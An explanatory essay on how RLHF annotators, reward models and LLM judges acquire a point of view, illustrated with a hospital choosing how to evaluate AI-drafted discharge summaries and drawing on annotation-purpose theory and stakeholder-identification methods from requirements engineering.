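# Deciding whose perspectives an AI evaluator should represent, and who decides

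## What an AI evaluator is and where its point of view comes from

An AI evaluator is any person, model or panel whose verdicts developers use to train or test an AI system. Developers need evaluators because there is no answer key for much of what AI systems now produce, such as a summary of a patient's two weeks in hospital or a reply to someone who has just lost a job. Someone has to judge which version is better, and a person with a different background, employer or set of worries may judge differently, which may change the resulting system.

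The systems in question are mostly large language models, the programs behind chatbots. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a vast body of text, and at that stage it reproduces the patterns in that text, including abusive and false ones. Evaluators are used after this stage. The two main kinds are people whose comparisons train a reward model and language models that grade outputs against written criteria.

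### Learning from people's comparisons

The dominant method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, breaks it into four steps. First, annotators, whom a developer pays or asks to rate outputs, rank several of a language model's outputs for the same prompt. Second, the developer combines the rankings where more than one annotator saw the same outputs. Third, the developer uses the result to train a reward model, a second model that takes any prompt and output and returns a single number. Fourth, the developer adjusts the language model so that its outputs earn higher numbers. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the reward model and train directly on the comparisons, which still come from annotators.

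Reward models usually rest on an old formula for paired contests, the Bradley–Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two outputs, then

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the annotators' choices. Equal scores mean even odds, and a one-point lead means A wins about 73 times in 100.

The formula gives each output only one score. Suppose that 60 out of 100 annotators prefer A, and that the 40 who prefer B are all patients. The reward model scores A about 0.4 higher than B and does not record who the 40 were. The last step can then widen the gap. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard result that training multiplies the original probability of each output by exp(β × r), where r is the output's score and β sets how strongly training favours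 higher scores. If a model originally produced only A and B, equally often, then with β at 5 it now produces A about 88 per cent of the time and B about 12 per cent, although 40 per cent of the annotators preferred B.

### Grading by a language model

Human comparisons are slow and expensive, so developers increasingly use an LLM judge, a language model prompted or trained to grade an AI system's outputs. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes such judges as a scalable proxy for human preference and points out that their grades can also supply the reward in training. A judge's standards can therefore end up in the trained system, as a reward model's can.

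AI judges are now common in medicine. In *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 134 studies and found the same three stages in them. Researchers first define the task and a rubric (the list of criteria, with a scale for each). They then configure the judge, nearly always through its prompt and sometimes with worked examples, reference documents or further training. Finally, they check its verdicts, often against those of human experts.

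Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, built an AI judge to score AI-written summaries of patients' records, meant for a doctor about to see the patient. Like the human raters, the judge received the original notes, the summary, the specialty of the doctor who would read it, and a rubric of nine attributes that included accuracy, thoroughness, brevity and stigmatising language. On 40 test summaries, the researchers compared the median scores of seven physicians with the median scores from seven runs of the judge. The best model reached an intraclass correlation of 0.818, where 1 is perfect agreement. It took 22 seconds per summary, compared with about ten minutes for a physician. This is a strong result, but it shows agreement with physicians on a rubric that reflects the physician's point of view, and the study did not ask whether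 patients would have given the same scores.

### A hospital and its discharge summaries

When a patient leaves hospital, the hospital sends a discharge summary, which sets out the diagnosis, treatment and follow-up plan, to the clinicians who take over. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) compared 292 summaries written by physicians at a Dutch university hospital with a second version of each, written by a language model inside the hospital's record system. Eight clinicians rated them without knowing which was which, two clinicians to a pair. The two versions had the same median total, 14 points out of 15, but both raters trusted the physician's version in 95.5 per cent of cases and the model's in 85.3 per cent. The hospital now offers the model's drafts to its doctors, who must review and edit them.

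A hospital with similar software might set up an LLM judge to score every draft summary, and its management might plan to use the average scores when it next chooses a model. The second use is realistic because, according to *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, clinicians, developers and hospital governance bodies may all consult automated scores when they select models. A judge that applied a narrow standard for a good summary would then affect thousands of documents, including ones that no committee member ever reads.

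The hospital doctor who signs the summary, the family doctor who takes over the care, and the patient all have an obvious interest in those scores. They are all stakeholders, meaning people, groups or organisations that use a system, shape it or are affected by it. An indirect stakeholder is affected by a system without using it. The patient is an indirect stakeholder because the tablets they take next week may depend on what the drafting software wrote, even though they never use it.

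A role is a position from which someone judges outputs, such as patient or ward nurse. Many people can share a role, and a person can have more than one; a surgeon who has just had a hip replaced is both doctor and patient. A perspective is what someone in a role notices, values and fears when judging an output. The hospital doctor, at the end of a shift, may value a draft that needs no correction. The family doctor may look first for the drug that the hospital stopped and the reason. The patient may want to know which symptoms should prompt a phone call, and may mind a phrase like "failed to comply". These examples are guesses, and much of the work is to replace such guesses with something better.

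An evaluator's role list records the roles it is meant to represent, with the weight and source of each. The hospital's first role list has three entries, all of which are there because somebody thought of them. Who else belongs on the list is still an open question.

### Where a point of view enters

A series of smaller decisions, most of which look technical, determines whose standards the judge will apply. The hospital's plan so far does not settle this.

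The choice of annotators is the most visible source of an evaluator's point of view. OpenAI was unusually frank about this in its 2022 work on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Coyne quotes the researchers as saying they were "aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They picked annotators partly by how often their answers agreed with the researchers' own, with a soft cut-off of 75 per cent agreement. In the same year, Anthropic did not filter its workers by agreement and mostly let them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. The Dutch study used four junior and four senior clinicians, so its scores for completeness reflect clinicians' judgments.

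Instructions also matter, because small differences in wording can change which standard the same annotator applies. Annotators asked which output best fits company policy will try to apply the company's standard. If they are asked whether most people would find an output offensive, they will estimate what the public thinks. If they are asked whether the system should be able to produce such an output at all, they are closer to casting a vote. Coyne argues that the right wording depends on which of three purposes the annotation serves, and complains that many instructions don't clearly fit any of them. The InstructGPT annotators had to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which doesn't specify whose standards they should use.

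An LLM judge gets much of its point of view from its rubric, so who writes the rubric matters more. *LCDS* (2025) presents a system for generating discharge summaries and includes the prompt for its judge. Under this prompt, the judge compares each summary with a physician's version and checks whether the dates are accurate, the required sections are present, and the instructions are specific enough to act on, for example about when to change a dressing. The last check would serve a patient well. But because the standard is a physician's text, the judge will have difficulty catching faults that physicians commonly share.

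Developers can also write principles for general use. In constitutional AI, a language model applies a list of written principles to outputs, and the designers normally choose the list. Coyne describes a variant, collective constitutional AI, in which an outside body chooses the list. That body is selected for its representativeness or some other claim to legitimacy.

Sometimes a model writes the evaluation criteria. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) compares rubrics that clinicians wrote for clinical notes with rubrics that a language model wrote from the same case materials. Only the clinicians' rubrics had to pass a validation test before use. You et al. describe judges that write their own criteria during the evaluation. Having a model write the criteria saves labour, but it raises the question of where the model got its idea of a good note.

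A developer may also tell a judge to play a role, or set several judges in different roles to argue. Croxford and colleagues tried this with three characters, the Analytical Perfectionist, the Efficient Multitasker and the Collaborative Team Player. All three were versions of a primary care physician. They differed in temperament and shared a job, so the panel held three voices and one role. (Whether a model told to answer as a patient judges as patients do is a separate and doubtful matter.)

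Then someone has to combine the verdicts. Li and colleagues found that healthcare studies commonly take a majority vote for categories and an average for numbers. The choice has measurable effects. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025), an experiment with 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people, reports that training which preserved the raters' disagreement achieved a 53 per cent greater reduction in toxic output than majority voting.

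Even adding scores involves a judgement about how much each one matters. In the Dutch study, the model's summaries scored lower on completeness and higher on conciseness, but the totals came out level because a point for one counted as much as a point for the other. A family doctor might not accept that trade-off. Of the 20 model-written summaries with the lowest completeness scores, nine lacked the management plan.

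The last source of an evaluator's point of view is the language model it is built from, which is easy to overlook because it involves no decision about people. A reward model starts as a language model, and some of that model's leanings survive the training. Christian and colleagues examined ten open reward models built on two families, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, by scoring one-word answers to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?". Llama-based models gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and Gemma-based models to words about relationships, such as "love". The researchers then trained their own reward models from both families on identical comparisons. The gap narrowed during training, but mitigating it took roughly 100,000 comparisons. Another team's models, whose training method deliberately retained more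 of the original language model, still showed a wide gap after more than 630,000. One-word answers are a small part of a model's behaviour, and a hospital would have little reason to worry about how a model scores "love" and "freedom". But the finding does mean that even a carefully balanced panel of annotators is training a model that already has leanings.

### Whose views the scores match

Attempts to measure whose views language models reflect go back to 2023, when Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues compared models' answers to opinion polls with those of the American public. Researchers have since applied the method to AI evaluators.

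*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) tested seven open reward models on 493 questions from US opinion surveys, giving each model every question with each possible answer. Elle converted a model's scores for the answers to each question into probabilities and compared this distribution with the answers of 60 demographic groups. How closely the distributions matched people's answers overall depended mainly on which model was used. The ranking of groups from best to worst matched was more consistent, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 between models, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The best match was with people from the American South with less formal education. The rankings were much more similar across models for income groups (a correlation of 0.91) than for citizenship (0.05). The seven models date from 2023, so the ranking may not hold for current ones.

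The best evidence on LLM judges comes from *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026). The study had 23 open-weight models rate the politeness of emails, the intimacy of tweets and the offensiveness of Reddit comments on five-point scales. It then compared their ratings with 43,402 judgments by 971 annotators of known gender, age, race and education, using a similarity score from 0 to 1 that reflects the spread of ratings as well as the average. When the prompt assigned no role, the models matched White and college-educated annotators best. The average gap in similarity between White and Black annotators was 0.047 for instruction-tuned models, the kind people normally use, and 0.089 for the base models they are built from. On a five-point scale, a gap of 0.047 is equivalent to moving about a fifth of the ratings by one step. The models matched men and women equally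 well.

That lean is modest, since instruction tuning alone raised similarity to annotators in general by 0.077, more than the racial gap among the tuned models. The material is also all in English, and each text had about six ratings, so one group's view of a text often rests on a handful of people. Still, the ordering of the groups held for the instruction-tuned models when the researchers accounted for differences in the number of annotators.

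An earlier study, *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025), reports a contrasting result. Across four datasets and three models, the best predictor of a model's agreement with an annotator was how much the human annotators disagreed about the item, rather than demographic differences. Both results can be true, because a judge can do worst on contested items for everyone and still be somewhat closer to one group than to another. Comparing whole distributions will also detect a lean that comparing single labels can miss.

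The judges' closeness to college graduates is harder to reconcile with the reward models' closeness to less educated Southerners. The two findings come from different models, and one concerns views on public policy while the other concerns perceptions of rudeness. Most likely, evaluators share no lean that a developer could look up once and correct for. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) supports this reading, reporting wide differences among ten reward models trained for similar purposes.

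Both studies leave another gap for the hospital because they sorted people by demographic group, not by role. A judge could match Black and White raters equally well and still score every summary as a hospital doctor would. To find out whether it does, the hospital would need family doctors and patients to rate the same summaries, and would first need to know which other roles to ask.

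## Deciding what the perspectives are for

Before the hospital asks anyone to rate its summaries, it should decide how it will respond to ratings it disagrees with. Suppose a patient gives a low rating to a draft that the medical director thinks is excellent. The director could overrule the patient, treat the rating as a sign that the doctors have missed something, or accept that patients have a say in how the hospital writes about them. Coyne calls the ideas behind these responses extension, evidence and authority, respectively.

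Under extension, annotators stand in for designers who don't have time to judge every output themselves. The annotators' job is to answer as the designers would, so the designers can freely overrule any answer they think is wrong.

When perspectives are used as evidence, annotators know something the designers don't, so ignoring them would be irrational. The evidence may concern a fact, such as whether a dose is correct, or what a community thinks, such as whether patients find a phrase insulting.

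When annotators serve as authorities, they have a say because of who they are. Their decision gives the developer a reason to act even if the developer remains unconvinced. Coyne compares a panel of such annotators to a "mini-legislature", and he doesn't think a lone annotator could have this authority. The panel must be a random or representative selection of the population, and the developer probably has to consent to its authority.

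### What each purpose requires

The choice of purpose affects the whole process. The table applies Coyne's recommendations to the hospital, with example questions.

| Purpose | Whom to choose | What to ask | How to check the work | How to treat disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to answer as the designers would | Does this draft meet our house standard? | Compare it with the designers' answers, or annotators with each other | As error; a majority vote will usually do |
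| Evidence about facts | People with the relevant knowledge | Given the record, is this dose correct? | Compare annotators with each other | As error; a majority vote will usually do |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most patients find this phrase insulting? | Avoid both comparisons | As part of the answer; keep the percentages |
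| Authority | A random, representative group | Should our summaries say this at all? | Avoid both comparisons | By a fair rule, which needs its own justification |

Majority voting suits questions of fact because of Condorcet's jury theorem. If five clinicians are each right 80 per cent of the time and err independently, the majority is right about 94 per cent of the time. The gain is smaller if they share blind spots, as doctors who trained together may. When the question is what patients think, a majority vote discards the finding, such as that 40 per cent of them dislike a phrase. When the purpose is authority, Coyne treats majority rule as a starting point. It is easier to defend when the same people vote on many issues, since those who lose one vote may win another.

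The purposes also differ in how much the panel's make-up matters. When the purpose is extension, Coyne thinks complaints that the panel is unrepresentative are misplaced, because nobody claimed it represented anyone but the designers. A survey of patients' views needs each group in roughly its true proportion. A search for possible harms needs variety more than proportion, because one dialysis patient may notice a danger that 50 other people would miss.

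### When agreement is a fair test

Developers often judge annotators by how far they agree with each other. A common measure is kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the share of pairs of ratings that agree, and P_e is the share that would agree by chance, given how often each answer occurs. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

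Suppose that on every summary 60 per cent of patients would answer yes and 40 per cent no. Two patients picked at random would agree 0.6² + 0.4² = 52 per cent of the time. Chance agreement is also 52 per cent, so kappa is 0. A perfectly representative panel would get the same score as people tossing weighted coins, and a hospital that used kappa as a quality check would dismiss the panel.

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, showed how much agreement between annotators depends on their instructions. They randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups and had each group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The group that gave personal opinions reached a kappa of 0.20. A group with detailed guidelines, asked whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, reached 0.78. The third group was asked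 the same question but given only a short definition, and it reached 0.15. Telling people to apply a standard is apparently not enough; the standard has to be written out in detail. The guidelines produced high agreement, but that doesn't establish whether their definition of hate speech was a good one.

Disagreement between annotators can be an error or a result, depending on what their judgments are for. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, reports about 73 per cent agreement between annotators. OpenAI's researchers wanted the annotators to apply the researchers' own preferences, so the remaining 27 per cent was a shortfall that clearer instructions might reduce. If they had been surveying the public, the disagreement would have been a result worth reporting.

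Low agreement on factual questions is a reason to look for the cause. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on whether AI answers to health questions met set criteria. The physicians split on 22.5 per cent of cases. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of a split, whereas genuine medical uncertainty had no effect. The hospital should therefore give its raters the full record before blaming them for disagreeing, although missing information accounted for only about 3 per cent of the variation in disagreement.

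### The case for a single expert

In *How many people should annotate my LLM outputs?* (2025), Hamel Husain, a consultant who has helped more than 30 companies set up evaluations, argues for a much simpler approach. He recommends that most small and medium-sized companies appoint one domain expert as a "benevolent dictator" over quality, such as a psychologist for a mental health chatbot or a lawyer for a tool that analyses contracts. The expert can take advice but has the last word, which keeps the standard consistent and stops the team from getting stuck in arguments. If a company thinks it needs five experts to judge one exchange, Husain suspects that its product's scope is too broad.

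He says the expert must be someone who "understands your users", and that large organisations or those that work across several cultures may need more than one. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, he adds that a company relying on its own leaders as experts should regularly check their assumptions against user feedback. The guide also describes his work with the software company Honeycomb, where three rounds of revision brought an LLM judge to over 90 per cent agreement with one expert, Phillip Carter. The judge assessed whether AI-written database queries did what users had asked, which a knowledgeable person can usually tell. Even so, Carter realised from reading the judge's reasoning that he had been inconsistent on some edge cases.

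In Coyne's terms, a single expert can extend a company's judgment or supply evidence about facts. One person can't be a representative panel and is a poor substitute for a survey.

The HealthBench data give Husain some support. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the identity of the physician explained only 2.4 per cent of the variation in verdicts, so few physicians were consistently stricter or more lenient than the rest. But 81.8 per cent of the variation remained unexplained, and some of that comes from particular physicians' reactions to particular cases. Two doctors might therefore give similar average scores across hundreds of summaries and still disagree about a particular one. One careful doctor may be enough if the hospital only wants to compare two models on accuracy, but it should get a second opinion if it wants to know whether a borderline draft is safe to send.

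Mental health is a harder case for Husain, even though his own example is a psychologist. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot responses on eight qualities, after a 90-minute session to align their use of the scales. Their agreement, measured by intraclass correlation, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and anything below 0.40 counts as poor. The psychiatrists agreed least on whether a response was clear about the limits of an AI. One gave 92 per cent of responses a 2 out of 5 on this, because the responses didn't explicitly remind the user that they came from an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

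Both positions are defensible, and a company that had appointed either psychiatrist as its only expert would have applied that psychiatrist's position to every user, perhaps without noticing there was a choice. Averaging the ratings helps little, because it produces a standard that none of the three holds. Three people are a very small sample, and the researchers present their result as proof only that such disagreement can occur. However, *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) describes an early trial in which 15 clinicians rated simulated chatbot conversations and matched each other only 36 to 48 per cent of the time, depending on the quality they were rating.

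Husain's advice works when the company is entitled to set the standard, or when the answer is a fact the expert can know. It fails when competent experts disagree about good practice, or when the answer depends on what other people understand or want. A simple precaution is to have a second expert rate a sample independently and to ask both experts for their reasons wherever they differ.

### Choosing a purpose for each part of a discharge summary

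A single evaluator may need more than one purpose, so Coyne mainly recommends dividing the annotation task into dimensions and choosing a purpose for each, depending on what would make an answer right. A medication dose is right or wrong whatever anyone believes, so it calls for evidence about facts. Offensiveness depends on a community's standards, so it calls for evidence about the community's views. When a question has no such standard, the choice is between extension and authority. Coyne would leave a chatbot's tone largely to its developer, who has a legitimate interest in how the product sounds. He would have a representative body decide whether a chatbot should take a position on who won the 2020 US election, which is a factual question, but one where refusing to answer affects democratic life.

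Factual accuracy is the easy part of evaluating the discharge summaries. The hospital needs clinicians with access to the full record, and can use their agreement with one another as a check. It should also ask patients about the facts they know best, such as whether they had stopped taking a tablet before admission.

Readability is also a matter of fact, but one about readers. In *Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter*, Bert, Rosset and colleagues (2026) gave 341 Italian adults either a conventional letter or a version GPT-4 had rewritten in simpler language, then tested their comprehension. The median score was 2 out of 5 for the conventional letter and 4 for the rewritten one. A standard readability formula gave the two letters almost the same score, so a judge relying on it would have missed the difference. Two doctors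 checked the rewritten letters for accuracy as a separate step, the sort of division Coyne recommends.

The same experiment shows why clinicians are the wrong people to ask about readability. Among those who read the conventional letter, people with a healthcare background had a median score of 3 and everyone else had a median of 1. Yet in *Evaluation of a large language model to simplify discharge summaries*, 12 medical experts rated whether simplified summaries were comprehensible for patients. They agreed that the summaries were comprehensible in 88 or 97 per cent of ratings, depending on the prompting method, but these ratings are evidence of what doctors expect patients to understand. Bert and colleagues used invented letters and assigned people to groups by whether their age was odd or even, so the size of the effect may not carry over to real patients. A hospital could still use their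 method by giving the summary to people like its patients and asking them when to take the tablets.

What to say about a poor prognosis is the hardest of the three and involves two questions. Clinicians can judge whether the prognosis is medically sound, but there is no expert answer to whether the summary should state it at all, because patients want different things. Prognosis was "particularly polarising" among the patients in *Information preferences of patients with chronic blood cancer*, and one man had never dared to ask how long he might live. A participant in *Medical information and decision-making in palliative cancer* wanted the odds because they would consider more chemotherapy only if it had about an 80 per cent chance of success. The vast majority of the young patients and parents in *Preferences for Communication About Prognosis Among Children With Cancer, Parents, and Oncologists*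 wanted to know, but several did not, some to protect their emotional well-being.

Kidney patients interviewed for *Navigating prognostic uncertainty with H.O.P.E* recommended letting each patient decide whether to hear their prognosis and how much to hear. No panel should make that decision for them, and a survey would be a bad way to settle it. If most patients wanted their prognosis in writing, an AI evaluator trained on the majority view would mark down every draft that left it out for patients who didn't.

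A representative panel of patients could still set the hospital's general rule. It could, for example, require staff to ask each patient and record the answer, and decide what the summary should contain if nobody asked. It would also have to consider the family doctor, who may need the prognosis to plan care. *Improving Large Language Models’ Summarization Accuracy by Adding Highlights to Discharge Notes* explains that US rules require providers to make such notes available to patients online, so keeping the prognosis in a document meant for doctors may not protect the patient. Once the panel has set the rule, the LLM judge can check whether each draft follows it. The judge then extends the panel's judgment instead of the management's, as Coyne says of AI systems that apply principles chosen by a representative body.

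Dividing the task leaves the hospital with several scores and no rule for trading them off. Coyne admits that his proposal doesn't settle this. He says that setting the weights raises the same question again, of whether to use extension, evidence or authority.

### What goes wrong when purposes mix

Suppose the hospital draws 100 patients at random to decide its rule on prognosis. Sixty would state the prognosis unless the patient objects, and 40 would leave it out unless the patient asks. To exclude careless raters, staff first run a screening test, using an answer key written by doctors who favour stating the prognosis. If the 40 fail, the remaining 60 all agree, and the hospital can announce that its patients fully support the policy.

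OpenAI screened the InstructGPT annotators in much the same way, which made sense because their job was to match the researchers. A panel with authority needs to be independent of the designers, and such a test removes that independence. Coyne calls this combination of authority and extension "flatly inconsistent". It also misleads the public, because the patients appear to take on responsibility for the policy while the hospital keeps control. The hospital could catch careless raters by asking questions with plain factual answers, such as which drugs a summary lists.

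Vague instructions, such as those OpenAI gave the InstructGPT annotators, can unintentionally mix purposes. If the hospital asks only whether a draft is "good", its raters will apply different standards, and the data won't show which standard each rater used.

Even a precise question can be the wrong one. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, made up four simple rules, including one for school meals, and collected judgments on 2,000 items for each. They asked some people only whether certain features were present, such as high sugar content, and showed others the rule and asked whether the item broke it. Although the rule depended entirely on those features, the factual answers implied more violations than people found when they judged by the rule, by 15 to 20 percentage points for the meals and for a rule about pets. Models trained on the factual answers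 found too many violations. A hospital that wants a judge to flag stigmatising language should therefore ask people whether a passage breaks its rule on stigma. Asking whether the passage mentions the patient's drinking, and inferring from that whether it breaks the rule, could produce a harsher judge than intended.

Some of these purposes are compatible. A jury's verdict carries weight both because juries tend to get the facts right and because their members are chosen at random, so evidence and authority can support each other. Extension and evidence can also coincide when the designers just want the system to be correct. They should then choose annotators who know the subject rather than annotators who resemble them.

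### Whether annotators can have authority at all

An obvious objection to the authority model is that the panel may seem to have no real authority, because the developer picks its members, writes the questions, decides how to count the answers and pays everyone involved.

Coyne replies that those in power can create roles that have power over them. Governments set up independent agencies to supervise them, and a developer could likewise design the process without interfering in its results.

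The reply shows that such authority is possible, but only if a developer gives up some control. A panel that management is free to ignore only supplies evidence, whatever its title, and the same goes for the public input exercises that some AI companies have run. The wording of the questions also matters. A hospital that asks whether to give life expectancy in weeks or in months has already decided that the summary will mention it. The panel therefore needs the right to reject questions and add its own. Before the panel meets, the hospital should publish which decisions it will accept as binding and the grounds on which it could refuse to carry one out, such as a legal duty.

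## Finding out who has a stake

A hospital can draw a panel only from groups it has thought of, and its role list still has three entries: hospital doctor, family doctor and patient. Finding the missing groups is an old problem in requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering concerned with what a system should do and for whom. Glinz and Wieringa (2007) write in *Stakeholders in Requirements Engineering* that the field began using the word "stakeholder" in the 1990s, when "client", "customer" and "user" had come to seem too specific. The earliest definition they know of, from 1993, already included people who stand to lose from a change.

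Glinz and Wieringa also give a test for whether a role is relevant. The people or organisations in it must meet at least one of seven conditions:

- they use the system or work in a process that it will change
- they manage, introduce, operate or maintain it
- they help to develop it
- they are responsible for the business or process it supports
- they have a financial interest in it
- they constrain it as regulators
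- it affects them negatively

The test helps settle arguments about a candidate, but someone has to suggest the candidate first. For example, a community pharmacist who dispenses the drugs on the summary qualifies because the drafting software will change a process they work in.

It makes sense to list stakeholders broadly at this stage and choose among them later. *A comprehensive approach to identifying key stakeholders in complicated software ecosystems* (2021) reports that managers of software on which many other products depend want to identify every type of stakeholder before deciding which ones are critical for the next release.

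### Searching outward from a baseline

Sharp, Finkelstein and Galal complained in *Stakeholder identification in the requirements engineering process* (1999) that the literature offered examples and categories of stakeholder but no help in finding the stakeholders of a specific system. Their method starts from a baseline of four groups: users, developers, legislators (anyone who sets rules for the system, such as a professional body) and decision-makers. Around each baseline role, the team looks for suppliers, who give that role information or do supporting work for it; clients, who receive or inspect what the role produces; and satellites, who deal with it in some other way. The team then repeats the search around each new role.

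At the hospital, the doctor who signs the summary is a baseline user. The laboratory and the ward nurse are suppliers, because their results and notes go into the draft. The family doctor is a client, and the person who trains doctors to use the software is a satellite. When the team repeats the search around the family doctor, it should find the community pharmacist, who receives the family doctor's prescriptions. The hospital never deals with that pharmacist directly, so a search limited to the hospital's own contacts would miss the role.

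Much of this work is interviewing. Alexander (2005), in *A Taxonomy of Stakeholders*, describes asking each person who else to speak to, and stopping when no new names come up or the new ones are irrelevant. Social scientists call this snowball sampling. Alexander considers asking this question almost an obvious good practice when gathering requirements, but he warns that the process can take a long time and expects it to reveal "only the stakeholders that everybody knows already".

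### Rings around a product

Alexander's alternative is a diagram of rings he calls an onion model. The product sits in the middle, which contains no people. The ring around it holds those who operate, maintain or support the product. The next ring adds those who benefit from its results, pay for it, promote it or run systems connected to it. The outermost ring holds everyone else with an interest. Each ring has "slots", standard kinds of role that a team replaces with the roles in its own project. The last column of this table lists roles the hospital might use to fill them.

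| Ring | Slots | Possible roles for the drafting software |
|---|---|---|
| Our system | Normal operator; maintenance operator; operational support | Hospital doctor; IT technician; software trainer |
| Containing system | Functional beneficiary; person responsible for a connected system; purchaser; product champion | Family doctor and patient; manager of the family practice's record system; procurement officer; medical director |
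| Wider environment | Negative stakeholder; political beneficiary; financial beneficiary; regulator; developer; consultant | Relative whose illness appears in the record; hospital board; software company's shareholders; data protection authority; software engineer; outside auditor |

Alexander deliberately avoids the word "user" because people apply it to anyone who operates the software or benefits from its results. A patient is seldom called a user, but the table clearly includes patients as beneficiaries. The table doesn't include machines, so if the software sends its output to another system, the stakeholder is the person responsible for that system.

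An empty slot is a reason to check whether the team has forgotten someone. Some slots are empty for good reason. For example, nobody maintains a distress flare, because a sailor fires it once and throws it away. Alexander and Robertson (2004), in *Understanding Project Sociology by Modeling Stakeholders*, recommend filling the rings in workshops or interviews by asking people what their own roles are, then asking who might belong in the empty slots. They pair the diagram with a template for listing what knowledge the project needs and who has it. People used to one of these tools may overlook a role that the other brings to mind.

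A long list of stakeholders can still have gaps. Alexander sorted the 37 roles in Volere, a widely used template, into his own slots and found that 25 were developers or consultants of some kind. The list included nobody responsible for a connected system and nobody who stood to gain financially or politically. The outer part of his own diagram can also hide gaps. Its "negative stakeholder" slot can cover a relative whose illness appears in the record, a nurse whose job changes and a neighbour who objects to a new data centre. A team that enters one of them will see the slot filled and may not look for the others.

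A party can be far from the centre of a project, with no interest in its purpose, and still have a decisive stake. Alexander recalls that English Heritage, a body that protects historic buildings, stopped a British railway resignalling project the day before its launch because the work would have demolished a Victorian viaduct.

The choice of centre affects who comes to mind. If the hospital draws the rings around its LLM judge, the operators are the staff who run the scoring, the main beneficiary is the management that reads the averages, and patients are near the edge. If it draws them around the drafting software, patients and family doctors are in the second ring. A developer of an evaluator should therefore put the system being evaluated at the centre, since people will feel that system's effects.

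Alexander's wider environment also includes hostile agents, such as hackers and fraudsters, who actively try to harm or exploit a system. An evaluator's opponent may be less dramatic, such as a software supplier whose contract depends on the judge's scores. The supplier has a reason to find out what the judge rewards and adjust its drafts to match, whether or not the changes make them more useful. The hospital needs to anticipate such behavior, but it has no reason to let the supplier's interests define a good summary. It should record hostile roles as threats, separately from the roles the judge is meant to represent.

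### Why the step is often done badly

Few people have tested these methods. *A systematic literature review of stakeholder identification methods in requirements elicitation* (Pacheco and Garcia, 2012) selected 47 studies, published between 1993 and 2011, from about 980 references. Most of the studies had no validation, so the reviewers could not tell what difference the methods made. Of the 40 studies that described how to identify stakeholders, six only listed possible ones. Another 23, including the one by Sharp and her co-authors, looked at how stakeholders interact, and 11 assessed them by their interests or skills. Only two of the 47 examined how a wrong list of stakeholders affects a system's requirements. *A Comparative Systematic Analysis of Stakeholder's Identification Methods in Requirements Elicitation* (Khan, Khan and colleagues, 2022) updated the review and found 17 methods,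 but still no standard one.

Pacheco and Garcia suggest two probable reasons why software teams do this step poorly. Teams may think the stakeholders are obviously the direct users, the client and the team itself. Or they may rely on the opinions of people who are easier to reach instead of searching for stakeholders, which produces less conflict in the short term. The reviewers did not measure either cause.

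The second reason deserves more attention from anyone building an evaluator, because it makes a bad list attractive. A hospital that asks its own doctors what patients want will have an answer within a week, and nobody will argue with it. The medical experts who judged whether patients could understand simplified summaries were likewise a convenient substitute for the patients.

Most practitioners don't regard finding stakeholders as their main difficulty. Alexander and Robertson asked 541 people in eight countries to choose their biggest problem with stakeholders, and 13 per cent chose discovering the right ones. Far more chose stakeholders' lack of skill in taking part (38 per cent) or managers' failure to commit time and money (34 per cent). Discovery may be easier, but it may also be under-reported, because a team is less likely to notice a stakeholder it has missed than one who has lost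 interest.

### Testing referral on a finished project

The fullest test of referral used a project at University College London (UCL), which in 2007 introduced a single system to replace separate access controls for places such as the library and the fitness centre. The project had more than 60 stakeholders, and the system had 30,000 users. Two years later, in her doctoral research, Soo Ling Lim tested whether people could identify the finished project's stakeholders by naming one another.

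Lim, Quercia and Finkelstein set out the method in *StakeNet* (2010). The analyst asks known stakeholders to recommend other stakeholders and other roles, draws a network in which each recommendation is a link, and ranks people by their position in it. Asking for roles as well as names is sensible because someone may know that night porters have to deal with lost cards but not know any night porters.

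Shape of Code's *Prioritizing project stakeholders using social network metrics* (2013), a re-analysis of the data that Lim made public, reports that the search started with 22 names and 28 roles. After four rounds and 61 responses, it had 127 names and 70 roles. Alexander's prediction that referral would find only the people everybody knows does not fit this result well, since the list of roles grew to two and a half times its starting number.

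To judge whether these were the right people, Lim reconstructed a list of the 85 actual stakeholders from the complete project documents and interviews with those involved. According to *StakeNet*, referral had high recall, meaning it found most of the stakeholders and roles on that list. Referral also uncovered a critical role that the project had overlooked, and the researchers concluded that the omission had significantly affected the project's success.

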